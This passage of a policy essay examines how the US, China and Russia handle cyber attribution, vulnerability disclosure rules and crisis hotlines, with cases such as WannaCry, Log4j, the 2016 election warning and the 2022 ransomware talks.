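Agencies could publish the technical traces of an attack without naming a country, then raise the accusation privately with the government they suspect. They would lose the deterrent effect of public blame, and journalists would soon ask who was behind the attack. But the accused government would have a chance to respond before its reputation was at stake.

### How the quarrel shaped the channels themselves

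The clearest example comes from the UN, where the secretariat proposed an online portal for cyber cooperation in 2025, partly to help states share information about how they respond to incidents. Wang objected that some countries exaggerate attribution for political ends, so such a function "could be used as a tool for spreading disinformation".

In the same speech he supported the UN's directory of contacts and encouraged states to share information through it, provided each state could decide what its own contacts would discuss. He presumably saw the directory differently from a portal because a message to a contact reaches one government, while an entry on a portal could become an accusation in front of all 193 members. China's position therefore favours private, bilateral exchange, which is roughly what the AI channel offers.

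The European Leadership Network, a think tank, made a similar complaint about the OSCE's cyber measures in 2025, rating them "Effective but challenges with cyber attribution". The OSCE's consultations were meant to keep suspicions about who was behind an attack private. Pleil knew of no real case in which a state had used them, though such talks could have stayed secret.

*Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022) brought together researchers from the Carnegie Endowment in Washington and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. One chapter treats "ill-substantiated" attribution as a legal problem, and another explains what the US government hopes to achieve by naming attackers. Scholars from both countries could evidently discuss the subject, but the accusations since 2022 suggest that their work did little to change their governments'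 behavior.

### Asking for it to stop

A channel may still help if the caller asks only for the activity to end, without assigning blame, as emergency teams already do with hijacked servers. For example, the United States might ask China to stop an attempt to break into the control system of an Ohio waterworks through a server in Nanjing. China would lose nothing by switching the server off if criminals had rented it, and if a ministry had rented it, China could still switch it off without explaining why or taking the matter further.

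The last UN expert group set out rules for this kind of exchange in its 2021 report. The victim should notify the state the activity is coming from, and that state should acknowledge the notice and make every reasonable effort to help establish what happened. Sending the notice does not imply that the recipient is responsible, and acknowledging it does not mean agreeing with its contents. The experts also encouraged the two states to consult and to count the results as part of the evidence, so a victim that followed the rules would contact the other state before accusing it.

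The rules build on the 2015 norm that states should not knowingly allow wrongful cyber acts from their territory. UNIDIR's *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023) traces that norm to the legal principle of due diligence. The United States does not accept due diligence as a general obligation in international law, but it holds that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps" against it. The CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)* quotes China's position that no state shall knowingly allow its territory to be used for such activity.

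On paper, the two governments agree here on something that does not require them to settle who is guilty. But the Chinese wording is broader and covers activity that undermines a state's "national security or interests". Beijing could invoke it against a dissident's website hosted in California, which American officials would refuse to take down. Singapore asked in 2021 how much a state must know, and how serious the harm must be, before it has to act, and states have not agreed on an answer.

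A request can also seem more accusatory than the UN rules intend. In the American view, before taking countermeasures a state must normally call on the responsible government to stop. An official in Beijing who receives a polite request about a server in Nanjing might therefore wonder whether it is the first step towards retaliation. The sender could reduce this risk by using the UN experts' own words to state that the notice makes no claim about responsibility.

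Many requests would fail even without disputes over attribution. Grigsby noted in 2015 that emergency teams sometimes leave each other's requests unanswered for days, and that some contacts in the G8's round-the-clock network didn't answer the phone. A government that is spying deliberately does not want to stop, and neither Washington nor Beijing has promised to give up spying. Intruders can also hide where an attack comes from. US officials believe that the Nanjing firm's customers disguised their activity as ordinary consumer internet traffic, so a victim might trace an attack to a household's connection in a third country and have nothing in China to ask about.

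An answered request gives better evidence than a denial. If the attack on the waterworks stops an hour after the call and doesn't resume, the Americans have what they needed. If China shuts down one server after another and the same intruder returns each time, the Americans may reasonably become more suspicious. If nothing happens, they can later say so in public and show that they asked first.

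## Why do states hold back information about vulnerabilities?

States hold back information about vulnerabilities because the details that let another country repair a flaw also let it attack through that flaw, and the sender's own ministries and hospitals may run the same software. A state that uses a flaw for spying also loses that access once the software's maker repairs it.

*Sleight of hand*, a report for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), compares vulnerabilities to raspberries because both go bad quickly. Companies keep fixing flaws in their products, so an intelligence service needs a steady supply of new ones.

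### How a flaw gets repaired

Suppose a researcher in Prague finds that anyone can take control of a popular remote-access device, which lets staff log in from home. Under coordinated disclosure, the usual procedure among security researchers, she first tells only the manufacturer. The manufacturer reproduces the fault, works out which versions have it and writes a software patch. If other companies use the same code, a coordinator, often a national computer emergency team, brings them in. Everyone involved agrees to an embargo, which keeps the flaw secret until a set date. On that date the manufacturer releases the patch, and the flaw gets a number in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

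According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, researchers usually give the manufacturer up to 90 days before they publish a vulnerability. The deadline gives a slow company a reason to hurry.

Publishing a fix can expose users who haven't installed it, because attackers compare the repaired program with the old one to find the flaw. Himanshu Anand, an analyst at the network company Cloudflare, used a language model to compare versions of React, a common tool for building websites, and had a working attack in 30 minutes, where engineers used to need days. In AFP's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), Michael Daniel, formerly Barack Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, estimates that attackers exploit only five or six percent of flaws, but says they now do so within hours or days rather than months.

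### What CBM 16 asks for

In CBM 16, their 2016 measure on vulnerabilities, the OSCE states agreed to encourage responsible reporting and to share "associated information on available remedies". They didn't promise to warn each other about flaws that have no remedy yet or that their own intelligence services have found. Under the measure, governments that exchange such information should use protected channels, which can include the contacts in the OSCE directory.

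The Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania took responsibility for promoting the measure. Pleil describes an online course with a fictional case, and Dutch guidelines that help companies set up reporting policies. The OSCE also held a two-day workshop on coordinated disclosure. But few states have a national policy on coordinated disclosure, and none of Pleil's examples involves one government warning another about a flaw.

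### The American review

The NSA looks for flaws to exploit, but it found some so dangerous that its own hackers wanted to tell the manufacturer. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) traces the American review of such flaws, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to this problem. The Trump administration published the process's charter in November 2017.

An agency starts the process when it learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known. It sends a description to a secretariat run by the NSA, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. Several agencies then weigh whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret for a time. Under the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, the default is to disclose the flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in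 using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

Suppose the NSA had been the first to find the flaw in the device from Prague, and that an Iranian ministry and thousands of American clinics used the device. The White House fact sheet, *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, lists the questions officials would ask, including how widely the device is used, how likely others are to discover the flaw, and whether the NSA could get the same intelligence another way. They would also ask how many owners would install a patch, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch, and releasing one that few owners install may help attackers more than it protects users.

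The list gives little weight to people abroad. When officials estimate the benefit of a patch, they ask about American government systems, businesses and consumers. The only question about foreign partners is what harm would follow if they learned that the US government had known about the flaw. Officials may consider other things, but the list doesn't prompt them to ask how a patch would benefit a hospital in Osaka or Shanghai.

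The process also rests on a presidential policy, which can change at any time. *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (FCW, 2017) quotes a critic named Wilson as saying, "This is policy not law." A foreign government therefore has little reason to rely on the process, even if the United States follows it faithfully.

### WannaCry

WannaCry, the ransomware outbreak of May 2017, is the standard example of the harm that can follow when a state keeps a flaw secret. It spread using EternalBlue, a tool the NSA had built to exploit a flaw it had found in the way Windows computers share files. The NSA reportedly used the tool for years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a collection of NSA tools and began to publish them. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and the group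 published EternalBlue a month later.

On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers without users' help, locked the files on them and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. British hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the victims also included Chinese universities and Russia's interior ministry. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea, which denied it. NotPetya, released about six weeks later, also used EternalBlue.

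The Washington Times (2017) linked the publication of the American charter that November to the loss of such tools and the attacks that followed.

WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch was released, and its victims were mostly organisations that had not installed it, which weakens the case against the NSA. Had the NSA told Microsoft years earlier, many more machines would probably have been safe by 2017, but some would still have been running old software. Nobody outside the government can weigh the damage against the intelligence that EternalBlue had produced. However, the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft only after the tool had been stolen, when secrecy had lost most of its value.

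Besides being stolen, a flaw that a state keeps secret can be found by somebody else. If the chance of that is 1% a month, it is about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹²). If AI tools raise the monthly chance to 10%, the yearly chance is about 72%. These rates are invented, but there are signs that the chance is rising. When Anand reported a flaw in an online shop in April 2026, he learned that ten people had reported it before him in six weeks. Healey and Daniel argue that the American review needs to change because AI will find so many flaws.

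### China's two-day rule

On 12 July 2021 China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry issued rules on vulnerabilities, which took effect on 1 September, according to Mok's *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021). Suppliers of network products must repair flaws in them promptly. If a flaw is in another company's component, the supplier must notify that company immediately. Suppliers must also report flaws to an industry ministry platform within two days, according to the law firm Garrigues.

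Lawyers and researchers differ on which companies the duty covers. Garrigues says it applies to suppliers, while the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) also applies it to network operators. Cary and Del Rosso read it as covering flaws in products that a company only uses.

Much of the rest resembles coordinated disclosure. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They may not exaggerate its severity or release code that shows how to exploit it. The big difference is that a government ministry learns of the flaw before anyone can repair it, and the finder is required to report it.

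The Log4j case showed companies how seriously the ministry took this. Many thousands of programs use Log4j, a free component, to record what they do. In November 2021 a member of Alibaba Cloud's security team found that an attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. He told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. The flaw became public about two weeks later, and attackers around the world began to use it.

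In December the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from its threat-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it. Alibaba had followed coordinated disclosure and told the maker of the faulty component at once, as the Chinese rule required, but the rule also required it to tell the state. The penalty cost Alibaba little money, but it gives any Chinese researcher who finds a flaw as serious as the one in Log4j a good reason to tell the ministry within two days.

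### Where the Chinese reports go

Cary and Del Rosso used public regulations, membership lists and annual reports to trace where China's vulnerability reports go. The industry ministry must pass them to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC. CNCERT/CC shares the contents of its own database with partner organisations, which are supposed to use the information to protect customers. The partners include the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, and a Chinese army contractor that investigators have connected to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem. So a flaw that a company reports to comply with a safety rule can reach the security service in two steps.

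The security service also has its own database, to which 151 companies contribute. A top-tier company must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso add up the minimums for all the companies and get 1,190 researchers and 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. These are the totals required by the membership rules, and actual submissions may differ because companies may fall short, exceed their quota or submit the same flaw twice. The required 1,955 flaws equal about 4% of the 48,171 that entered the public catalogue in 2025, a total given in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*.

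The evidence that hackers then use these flaws is less direct:

- In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the security service's database delayed publishing serious flaws while hackers were using them. After the company published its findings, the database removed its historical data.
- Microsoft reported in 2022 that groups based in China were using more zero-days, and called the new rule the "likely" reason. Cary and Del Rosso point out that less than a year of data doesn't make a trend.
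- A leak from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, included a staff discussion about asking the police ministry for zero-days from a Chinese hacking contest, the Tianfu Cup. A researcher quoted by Insurance Journal (2025) called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry.
- CNCERT/CC's database used to publish a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year. In 2022 it published ten.

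An innocent explanation for the last item is that the database now waits for a patch before publishing. Cary and Del Rosso doubt that this explains all of it, because patches should eventually have appeared and the database should then have published the flaws. They also learned of a foreign company that reported flaws in its products to the ministry but received no reports of flaws that others had found in them.

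This is good evidence that the security service can see the reports, but weaker evidence of how often it uses them in attacks. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from the US congressional commission USCC, states without qualification that the ministry "exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the Chinese government". The rule may also help Chinese defenders. If security companies can read the reports, which Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm, they can learn to detect attacks before a patch exists.

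### Microsoft's limits of 2025

Foreign companies adjusted to the Chinese rule. Microsoft runs a programme that tells selected security companies about flaws shortly before it releases the patches, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. Its members have included Chinese companies. In July 2025 intruders, some of whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state, used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint document software to break into the systems of hundreds of organisations. The attacks began around the time the first patches came out, and Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked the details. No public evidence has established a leak.

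In August Microsoft confirmed that it had stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those members would instead get a general written description, at the same time as the patch.

Microsoft now decided access by the law a company operates under, so honest Chinese antivirus firms lost it along with any dishonest ones. Microsoft had little choice, since even an honest firm could not withhold information the ministry was entitled to. Likewise, an engineer on a Japanese emergency team may trust her counterpart at CNCERT/CC completely and still have good reason not to tell him about an unpatched vulnerability.

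### The European duty and the fear of a honeypot

Like China, the EU now sets a deadline for reporting vulnerabilities. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are already exploiting. They must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours to a national emergency team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

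| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | None in general | Yes | Yes |
| Which flaws | Any, by choice | Any | Those that attackers already exploit |
| Deadline | By convention, up to 90 days before publication | 48 hours | 24 hours, then 72 |
| First recipient | Usually the manufacturer | Industry ministry | Emergency team and ENISA |

The European deadline is shorter, but the duty covers far fewer flaws. At least one attacker already knows about each flaw it covers, so a European report reveals less than a Chinese report of a flaw that nobody has used.

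In October 2023, several dozen security specialists warned in an open letter that the draft EU Cyber Resilience Act would give dozens of government agencies access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which would attract thieves. They asked that manufacturers report flaws only after a fix was available and that the law ban agencies from using the reports for spying or attack. The final law kept the 24-hour reporting deadline but lets an emergency team delay passing a report to other countries on security grounds. WannaCry, which used a stolen NSA tool, supports the objection, since an emergency team is unlikely to be more secure than the NSA.

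Cary and Del Rosso raised the same worry in 2023 about copying China's database in the United States. In July 2026 the White House opened Gold Eagle, a clearing house for flaws found with AI. The White House had not explained how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The order behind Gold Eagle gives the NSA director a seat, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. American companies take part by choice, and the stated purpose is to speed up repairs. But an official in Beijing could fairly say that Gold Eagle, like the Chinese databases, puts flaws within reach of an agency that carries out cyberattacks.

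### When does an early warning pay?

Suppose American officials learn of a flaw in software that both countries use, and consider warning China before a patch exists. They gain something if China defends itself earlier, because worms cross borders and attackers use hijacked machines in one country against another. They lose something if China attacks through the flaw instead. Call the gain G, the loss L and the chance of exploitation p. Sharing pays if

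G > p × L, or equivalently p < G / L.

If sending a warning brings a gain of 2 and risks a loss of 40, in the same unit, it is worth sending only when the chance of the loss is below 2/40, or 5%. At 4%, the expected loss is 1.6, which is less than the gain. At 10%, it is 4, twice the gain.

The numbers are invented, but the loss is plausibly much larger than the gain, and if so, even modest suspicion is enough to stop the message. The reporting rule raises the risk of misuse. If there is a 1% chance that a Chinese company would misuse a flaw and a 10% chance that a state agency would do so after the mandatory report, the chance that at least one of them misuses it is 1 − (0.99 × 0.90), or about 11%, which moves the company from well inside the limit to well outside it.

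The chance p should include only the risk that the warning adds. If China had a 20% chance of finding and using the flaw anyway, and the warning raises this to 23%, the added risk is 3 percentage points, which is below the limit, so sharing is worthwhile. Secrecy therefore becomes less useful as AI tools make it more common for several people to find the same flaw.

The sender may also be using the flaw to gather intelligence. If it expects to lose intelligence worth 1.5 once China repairs its systems, the net gain from sharing falls from 2 to 0.5 and the limit from 5% to 1.25%. If the intelligence is worth more than 2, sharing would leave the sender worse off, so it would stay silent even if relations improved and it trusted the other side completely.

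Once most users have installed a patch, the loss might fall to 4 and the gain to 1, which would put the limit at 25%. This is consistent with CBM 16, under which states share remedies, and with Microsoft's decision to send its descriptions on the day it releases the patch.

### Warning without giving the flaw away

A government can often send the useful part of a warning while withholding the dangerous details. The American charter mentions the option of giving certain recipients advice on protecting themselves "without disclosing the particular vulnerability". The table illustrates this with the remote-access device from Prague.

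| Detail | What a defender can do with it | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Effect: an outsider can take control | Judge how urgent it is | That a serious flaw exists |
| Affected product: versions 4 to 6 | Find its own devices | Where to look |
| Workaround: switch off remote administration | Protect them before a patch exists | Roughly which part is faulty |
| Technical cause | Write a repair or a precise detection rule | Most of what an attack needs |
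| Sample attack code | Test its defences | A ready-made weapon |

The information in the first three rows fits into two sentences, which a diplomatic contact could pass on without understanding the flaw. Suppose this short warning preserves three quarters of the gain from sharing full details (1.5 out of 2) and cuts the chance of exploitation from 12% to 3%. Sharing full details would carry an expected loss of 4.8 against a gain of 2, so the sender would withhold them. The short warning would carry an expected loss of 1.2 against a gain of 1.5, so it is just worth sending.

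The recipient of a short warning cannot easily check it, and if the advice is to switch off remote administration, an engineer may have to drive to forty pumping stations. An official who distrusts the sender might suspect that the warning is a trick to make him disable something useful. It helps if the maker or a third country's emergency team can confirm the advice.

A warning that leaves out details also reveals more than it used to. In April 2026, according to The Decoder, a security team published a flaw in Linux, the operating system on most servers, that it had found with a one-hour AI scan. If someone with such a tool learns that versions 4 to 6 of a device have a serious flaw in remote administration, they may not need the remaining details to find it. The sender can make the warning less specific by advising users to restrict remote access on all devices of that type, but fewer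 users will then follow the advice.

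## How far did distrust close the channels?

Distrust between the United States and Russia helped end their regular talks on cyber incidents in 2014 and again in 2022, but it did not stop them from using an emergency line in October 2016. Relations were already hostile when the White House sent Moscow a warning over that line, and Moscow replied. The two countries are the best test of whether distrust closes such channels because they had a full set of them, staff on duty, and many complaints about each other.

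### The three links of 2013

On 17 June 2013, at a summit in Northern Ireland, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to connect their governments at three levels, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* describes.

The two national emergency teams would regularly send each other indicators of compromise that seemed to come from the other's territory, so that engineers could act early.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry formal inquiries about "cybersecurity incidents of national concern". The two sides had agreed in 1987 to create these centres. The American one is in the State Department and the Russian one in the Ministry of Defence, and both have staff on duty day and night. They switched from fax machines to encrypted e-mail in late 1995, according to the blog post *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016).

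Chris Painter, then the State Department's senior cyber diplomat, recalled that the Russians had wanted the third link, the voice line between the US Cybersecurity Coordinator and Russia's Security Council. A former White House staff member told The Daily Beast that technicians tested the voice lines with Moscow every day (*This Hotline Could Keep the U.S. and Russia From Cyberwar*).

The presidents also created a working group on cyber threats. Days before the summit, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden had begun leaking NSA documents, and Russia soon gave him asylum. Obama cancelled a separate meeting with Putin, but the working group still held its first session in Washington on 21–22 November, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*.

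### The break over Ukraine

Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014 led to the end of the working group, which belonged to a larger US–Russian commission. By 2 April the United States had suspended several of the commission's projects and some police cooperation, according to Interfax's *U.S. suspends several cooperation projects with Russia, diverts funding to Ukraine* (2014). RFE/RL reported that American officials would skip the next two working-group meetings and had no others scheduled. The cyber group eventually disappeared along with the whole commission, the Russian journalist Elena Chernenko writes in *Cyber Space* (2018).

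Washington did this in response to the seizure of Crimea, and gave no sign that it thought Russia had misused the cyber group. Displeasure is easily confused with distrust because both reduce contact. But a government that wants to show its anger may stop talking even about subjects on which it believes the other side, whereas it may still want to ask questions when it distrusts the replies.

The links stayed in place after the working group ended. In April 2016 officials from the White House, the State Department and the FBI met the Russians in Geneva to review the 2013 measures, and one of the U.S. officials told CNN (2016) that the hotline remained in force. They stressed that the meeting was not a return to normal. Chernenko considers such informal meetings fruitless because the officials had no mandate.

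Nobody has published how much the emergency teams exchanged over their link. American press reports in 2016 said that the Obama administration had never used the cyber line before that October, though this might mean only that the White House had sent no warning over it. Russia's special envoy for information security wrote in The Jakarta Post (2019) that the two sides had used the channel "more than once" and kept up a lively dialogue on technical matters. Luke Dembosky, formerly the US Justice Department's cyber attaché in Moscow, told The Daily Beast at about the same time that there was "little-to-no cooperation on the day-to-day stuff". The two men may be describing different years.

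### The warning of October 2016

On 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, the American risk reduction centre sent Moscow a message about hacking aimed at election systems. It was the last of several warnings. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, the director of the CIA had already warned the head of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and Obama had confronted Putin in China in September. On 7 October, the day the US government publicly blamed Russia, the national security adviser, Susan Rice, gave the Russian ambassador a letter for Putin. A reply came about a week later, which she described as "denial and obfuscation".

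Rice told the committee that the Americans also used the cyber link because Russian officials often complained that Washington ignored the official channels, and a message through one of them would answer that complaint. She did not see using the link as an escalation. Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, expected its use to show "how serious we were". An anonymous official quoted by Lawfare said the choice of channel "was part of the messaging".

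The text is still secret. The first message referred to the public accusation of 7 October and to the scanning of state election systems, but the Senate committee's published report redacts the passage it quotes. An official gave NBC Philadelphia one line of the text: "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." Another official told NBC that the message was "muddled" because it set out no consequences.

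Accounts of Moscow's reply conflict. Daniel said Moscow answered after a couple of days, asked for more information, and that this was "the last of the communication". The Senate committee, which had the State Department's copies, counted eight messages, four from each side, and found that only three of the eight had any substance. The Americans followed their first message with technical details. The Russians denied any connection with the activity and said some of it had hit them too.

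Oleg Khramov, the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, described two American requests in The Moscow Times' *Russia Reveals U.S. Appeals for Help in Election Hacking Investigation* (2017). He called the first vague and said the second, in early 2017, included specific internet addresses. He claimed that Russia gave "exhaustive answers" and that Washington never followed up. Nikolai Murashov, an FSB official, said Russia sent its full answer before Donald Trump's inauguration, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Ready to Publish Correspondence on Alleged U.S. Election Interference* (2018).

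These accounts mostly fit together. The "more information" reply that Daniel described was probably Russia's first, and the Americans then sent more. If Khramov and Murashov both have their dates right, Moscow answered the detailed request in less than three weeks, since Trump took office on 20 January. But only Russian officials call the answer exhaustive, and the Senate committee's description suggests it was little more than a denial.

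The Americans had reason to discount the reply whatever it contained. Murashov's FSB centre for computer incidents wrote it, and the American message had entered Russia through the Ministry of Defence, which includes the GRU, the military intelligence service that the Senate committee links to the stolen e-mails.

It is also unclear whether the warnings worked. The director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told Congress after the election that the activity "seemed to have curtailed", CyberScoop reported. The Senate committee later found that Russia had continued to release stolen e-mails, run covert social media campaigns and penetrate state voting infrastructure through Election Day. It concluded that the warnings "may or may not have tempered" Moscow's activity.

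The correspondence then became part of the public dispute. American officials leaked parts of their own message within weeks. Russia later offered to publish the full correspondence, and its envoy said that Washington refused because the data were "sensitive". He took the refusal as a sign of a weak case, but Washington may have refused because its messages showed how the hackers had been traced. Officials on both sides now know that what they write on the line may end up in the press, which gives them a reason to be less frank.

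### The ransomware talks of 2021 and 2022

Attempts to revive the dialogue failed for four years. In July 2017 Trump and Putin announced regular cyber consultations, and Washington dropped the plan two days later. In February 2018 the Americans cancelled an informal meeting at the last minute, according to Chernenko.

A ransomware attack led the two governments to resume talks. In May 2021 a criminal gang attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and caused shortages on the East Coast. US officials traced the attack to Russia but did not blame the Russian state. Consultations began within weeks, before Joe Biden and Putin met in Geneva that June, according to *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*, by the Moscow think tank PIR Center. Biden asked Putin to act against the gangs and gave him a list of 16 sectors that should be off-limits to attack. The two sides formed an experts group, with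 Khramov leading the Russians.

On 14 January 2022 the FSB said that, at the request of US officials, it had arrested 14 people accused of working for REvil, a gang that had extorted hundreds of millions of dollars. The White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022) confirms that Washington had been passing information through the experts group, some of it about attacks on American infrastructure. The official believed that one of those arrested was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. Unusually for this subject, both governments agree that the US sent information, Russia received it and arrests followed.

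Washington and Moscow may not have agreed on why the raids took place. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that Russia had about 100,000 troops on Ukraine's border at the time and that many experts thought the raids were meant to ease the tension. The American official saw no connection with Ukraine but declined to speak for the Kremlin's motives. If the experts were right, Moscow could treat cooperation as a favour to grant when it wanted something. Moscow also gave up fairly little, since the suspects were criminals and not intelligence officers.

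Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the talks ended. On 7 April Khramov said Washington had announced it was closing the channel, according to TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*. He later dated the American withdrawal to March 2022, and a Russian deputy foreign minister told TASS the Americans gave no explanation. These details come from Russian officials, although the Atlantic Council's *Untangling the Russian Web* (2022) also dates the change to just after the invasion began. The Russian statements concern the experts group and do not make clear what happened to the cyber link between the risk reduction centres.

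In December 2025 Khramov said that cooperation could resume if Washington wanted it and complied with a 1999 treaty on legal assistance in criminal cases, according to Interfax (2025). He was describing renewed police cooperation and did not mention a crisis line.

### The calls Beijing did not take

China has sometimes left the line unanswered. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot, and landed at a Chinese base. The two presidents had had a hotline since 1998, but American officials said their calls to Beijing went unanswered for hours. Distrust is only one possible reason, because Chinese officials may have lacked the authority to speak until their leaders had settled on a position. Later refusals were openly political. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives,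 visited Taiwan, China cancelled several sets of military talks in protest. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defense ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, and said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for it. The two countries' top officers did not speak again until that December, a month after Biden and Xi met in California. Washington also protested by walking out of the talks with Russia in 2014, but it left the emergency lines open.

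### Other reasons for an idle line

Governments might leave a line unused for reasons other than distrust. The table lists cases that differ in the relations between the governments, the line and the incident.

| Case | Relations | Working line? | Grave incident? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russia, mid-2013 to early 2014 | Strained | Yes | None known | No inquiry on record |
| US–Russia, October 2016 | Hostile | Yes | Yes | Eight messages |
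| US–Russia, NotPetya, June 2017 | Hostile | Yes | Yes | No message on record |
| US–Russia, ransomware, 2021 | Hostile, but both presidents wanted talks | New experts group | Yes | Information sent, arrests |
| US–Russia, after the invasion, 2022 | Broken | Experts group closed | Yes | Talks ended |
| US–China, balloon, 2023 | Hostile | Yes | Yes | Call refused |

The lack of a grave enough incident probably explains why the cyber line was quiet early on, but it cannot explain the silence over NotPetya. The Daily Beast reported almost two years after that attack that the line had still been used only once. Relations in June 2017 were about as bad as in October 2016, and the staff and procedures were the same. One difference is that in 2016 the Americans were trying to prevent something on a known date. NotPetya did most of its damage within hours, and by the time Washington was ready to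 blame Moscow, there was little left for a message to prevent.

**The texts were vague.** The 2013 measures did not publicly define an incident of national concern or list what an inquiry should contain. In 2016 a working group on US–Russian relations recommended that the two governments agree on "the types of information" to share after a cyberattack, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. Vagueness seems to have caused delay that autumn, when the first American request lacked detail and Moscow asked for more. But Daniel says the two sides already had an agreed message template. The ransomware experts got results without any published agreement, so a better text would have done more to speed up an exchange than to start one.

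A shortage of people to run the channels is a good explanation for why many contacts in the UN directory missed its routine tests, but it does not fit the risk reduction centres, which had operated round the clock for decades. The voice line was more fragile because it depended on one named post at each end. In May 2018 the White House abolished the post at the US end, that of cybersecurity coordinator, and it does not seem to have said publicly who would take the calls.

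**Nobody in the United States was required to report the intrusion.** The FBI contacted Democratic National Committee staff many times in 2015 and 2016 about hackers in their network. Most of the senior officials the Senate committee interviewed first heard of the break-in from the *Washington Post* on 14 June 2016, after the party had gone to the newspaper. Even then they took it for ordinary espionage. Leaders cannot ask a rival government about an intrusion they don't know about, so a duty to report might have led them to ask months earlier.

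The delay in using the cyber link came from problems within Washington, few of which better relations with Russia would have solved. Eight weeks passed between Obama's talk with Putin and the message on the link, and former White House staff said that discussions about how and when to send it took weeks. The Senate committee lists what held the administration back that autumn, including the fear of seeming to help one candidate and the slow work of attribution.

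**Informal contacts were quicker.** FBI agents had worked in Moscow since 1994, according to Zero Day's *When Russia Helped the U.S. Nab Cybercriminals*. Fortune (2017) reported that police and security firms in the two countries had cooperated more closely on online fraud even as relations soured, which would have reduced the need for the formal links. Then, in December 2016, Russia arrested two FSB cyber officers and a Kaspersky investigator on suspicion of treason, and five experts at Western firms said that their Russian contacts had shrunk. If informal contacts had merely replaced the formal ones, traffic on the formal link should have grown when the informal contacts shrank. Dembosky's remark about day-to-day cooperation suggests that it did not. Distrust explains this case, though much of it was Moscow's suspicion of its own people who talked to Americans.

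The experts group is the clearest evidence that a political break can close a channel. Between January and March 2022, ransomware was still a problem and, as far as anyone has said, the officials stayed the same. The big change was the invasion, and the talks ended within weeks. For emergency messages, the evidence suggests that distrust was not the deciding factor, since equally hostile governments used the line in 2016 but apparently not over NotPetya.

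Distrust therefore seems mainly to damage regular talks and the value of a reply. It explains less about whether anyone sends a message, which depends more on whether the sender thinks something can still be stopped.

### Distrust as a reason to have a channel

Friendly governments can telephone each other, so arguably only rivals need a special line. The original nuclear hotline came out of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Miller (2024) describes how ordinary diplomacy was too slow and formal, so John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to improvise, while Kennedy's advisers puzzled over contradictory letters from Moscow. Kennedy hoped the line would help to avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings", but he did not expect it to make the two sides trust each other.

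Chernenko applies the same reasoning to false-flag attacks on infrastructure, because American and Russian doctrines both allow a military response to a major cyberattack. Governments that already expect the worst of each other are the most likely to be deceived by a false flag. She also cites the US–China agreement of 2015 as proof that rivals can make such deals.

The 2013 links survived Snowden's leaks and Russia's annexation of Crimea, and the White House used one when it was accusing Putin in person. Painter says that the Russians always answer the voice line, "no matter how bad things get". The ransomware talks began in a year when the United States had imposed new sanctions on Russia over cyberattacks.

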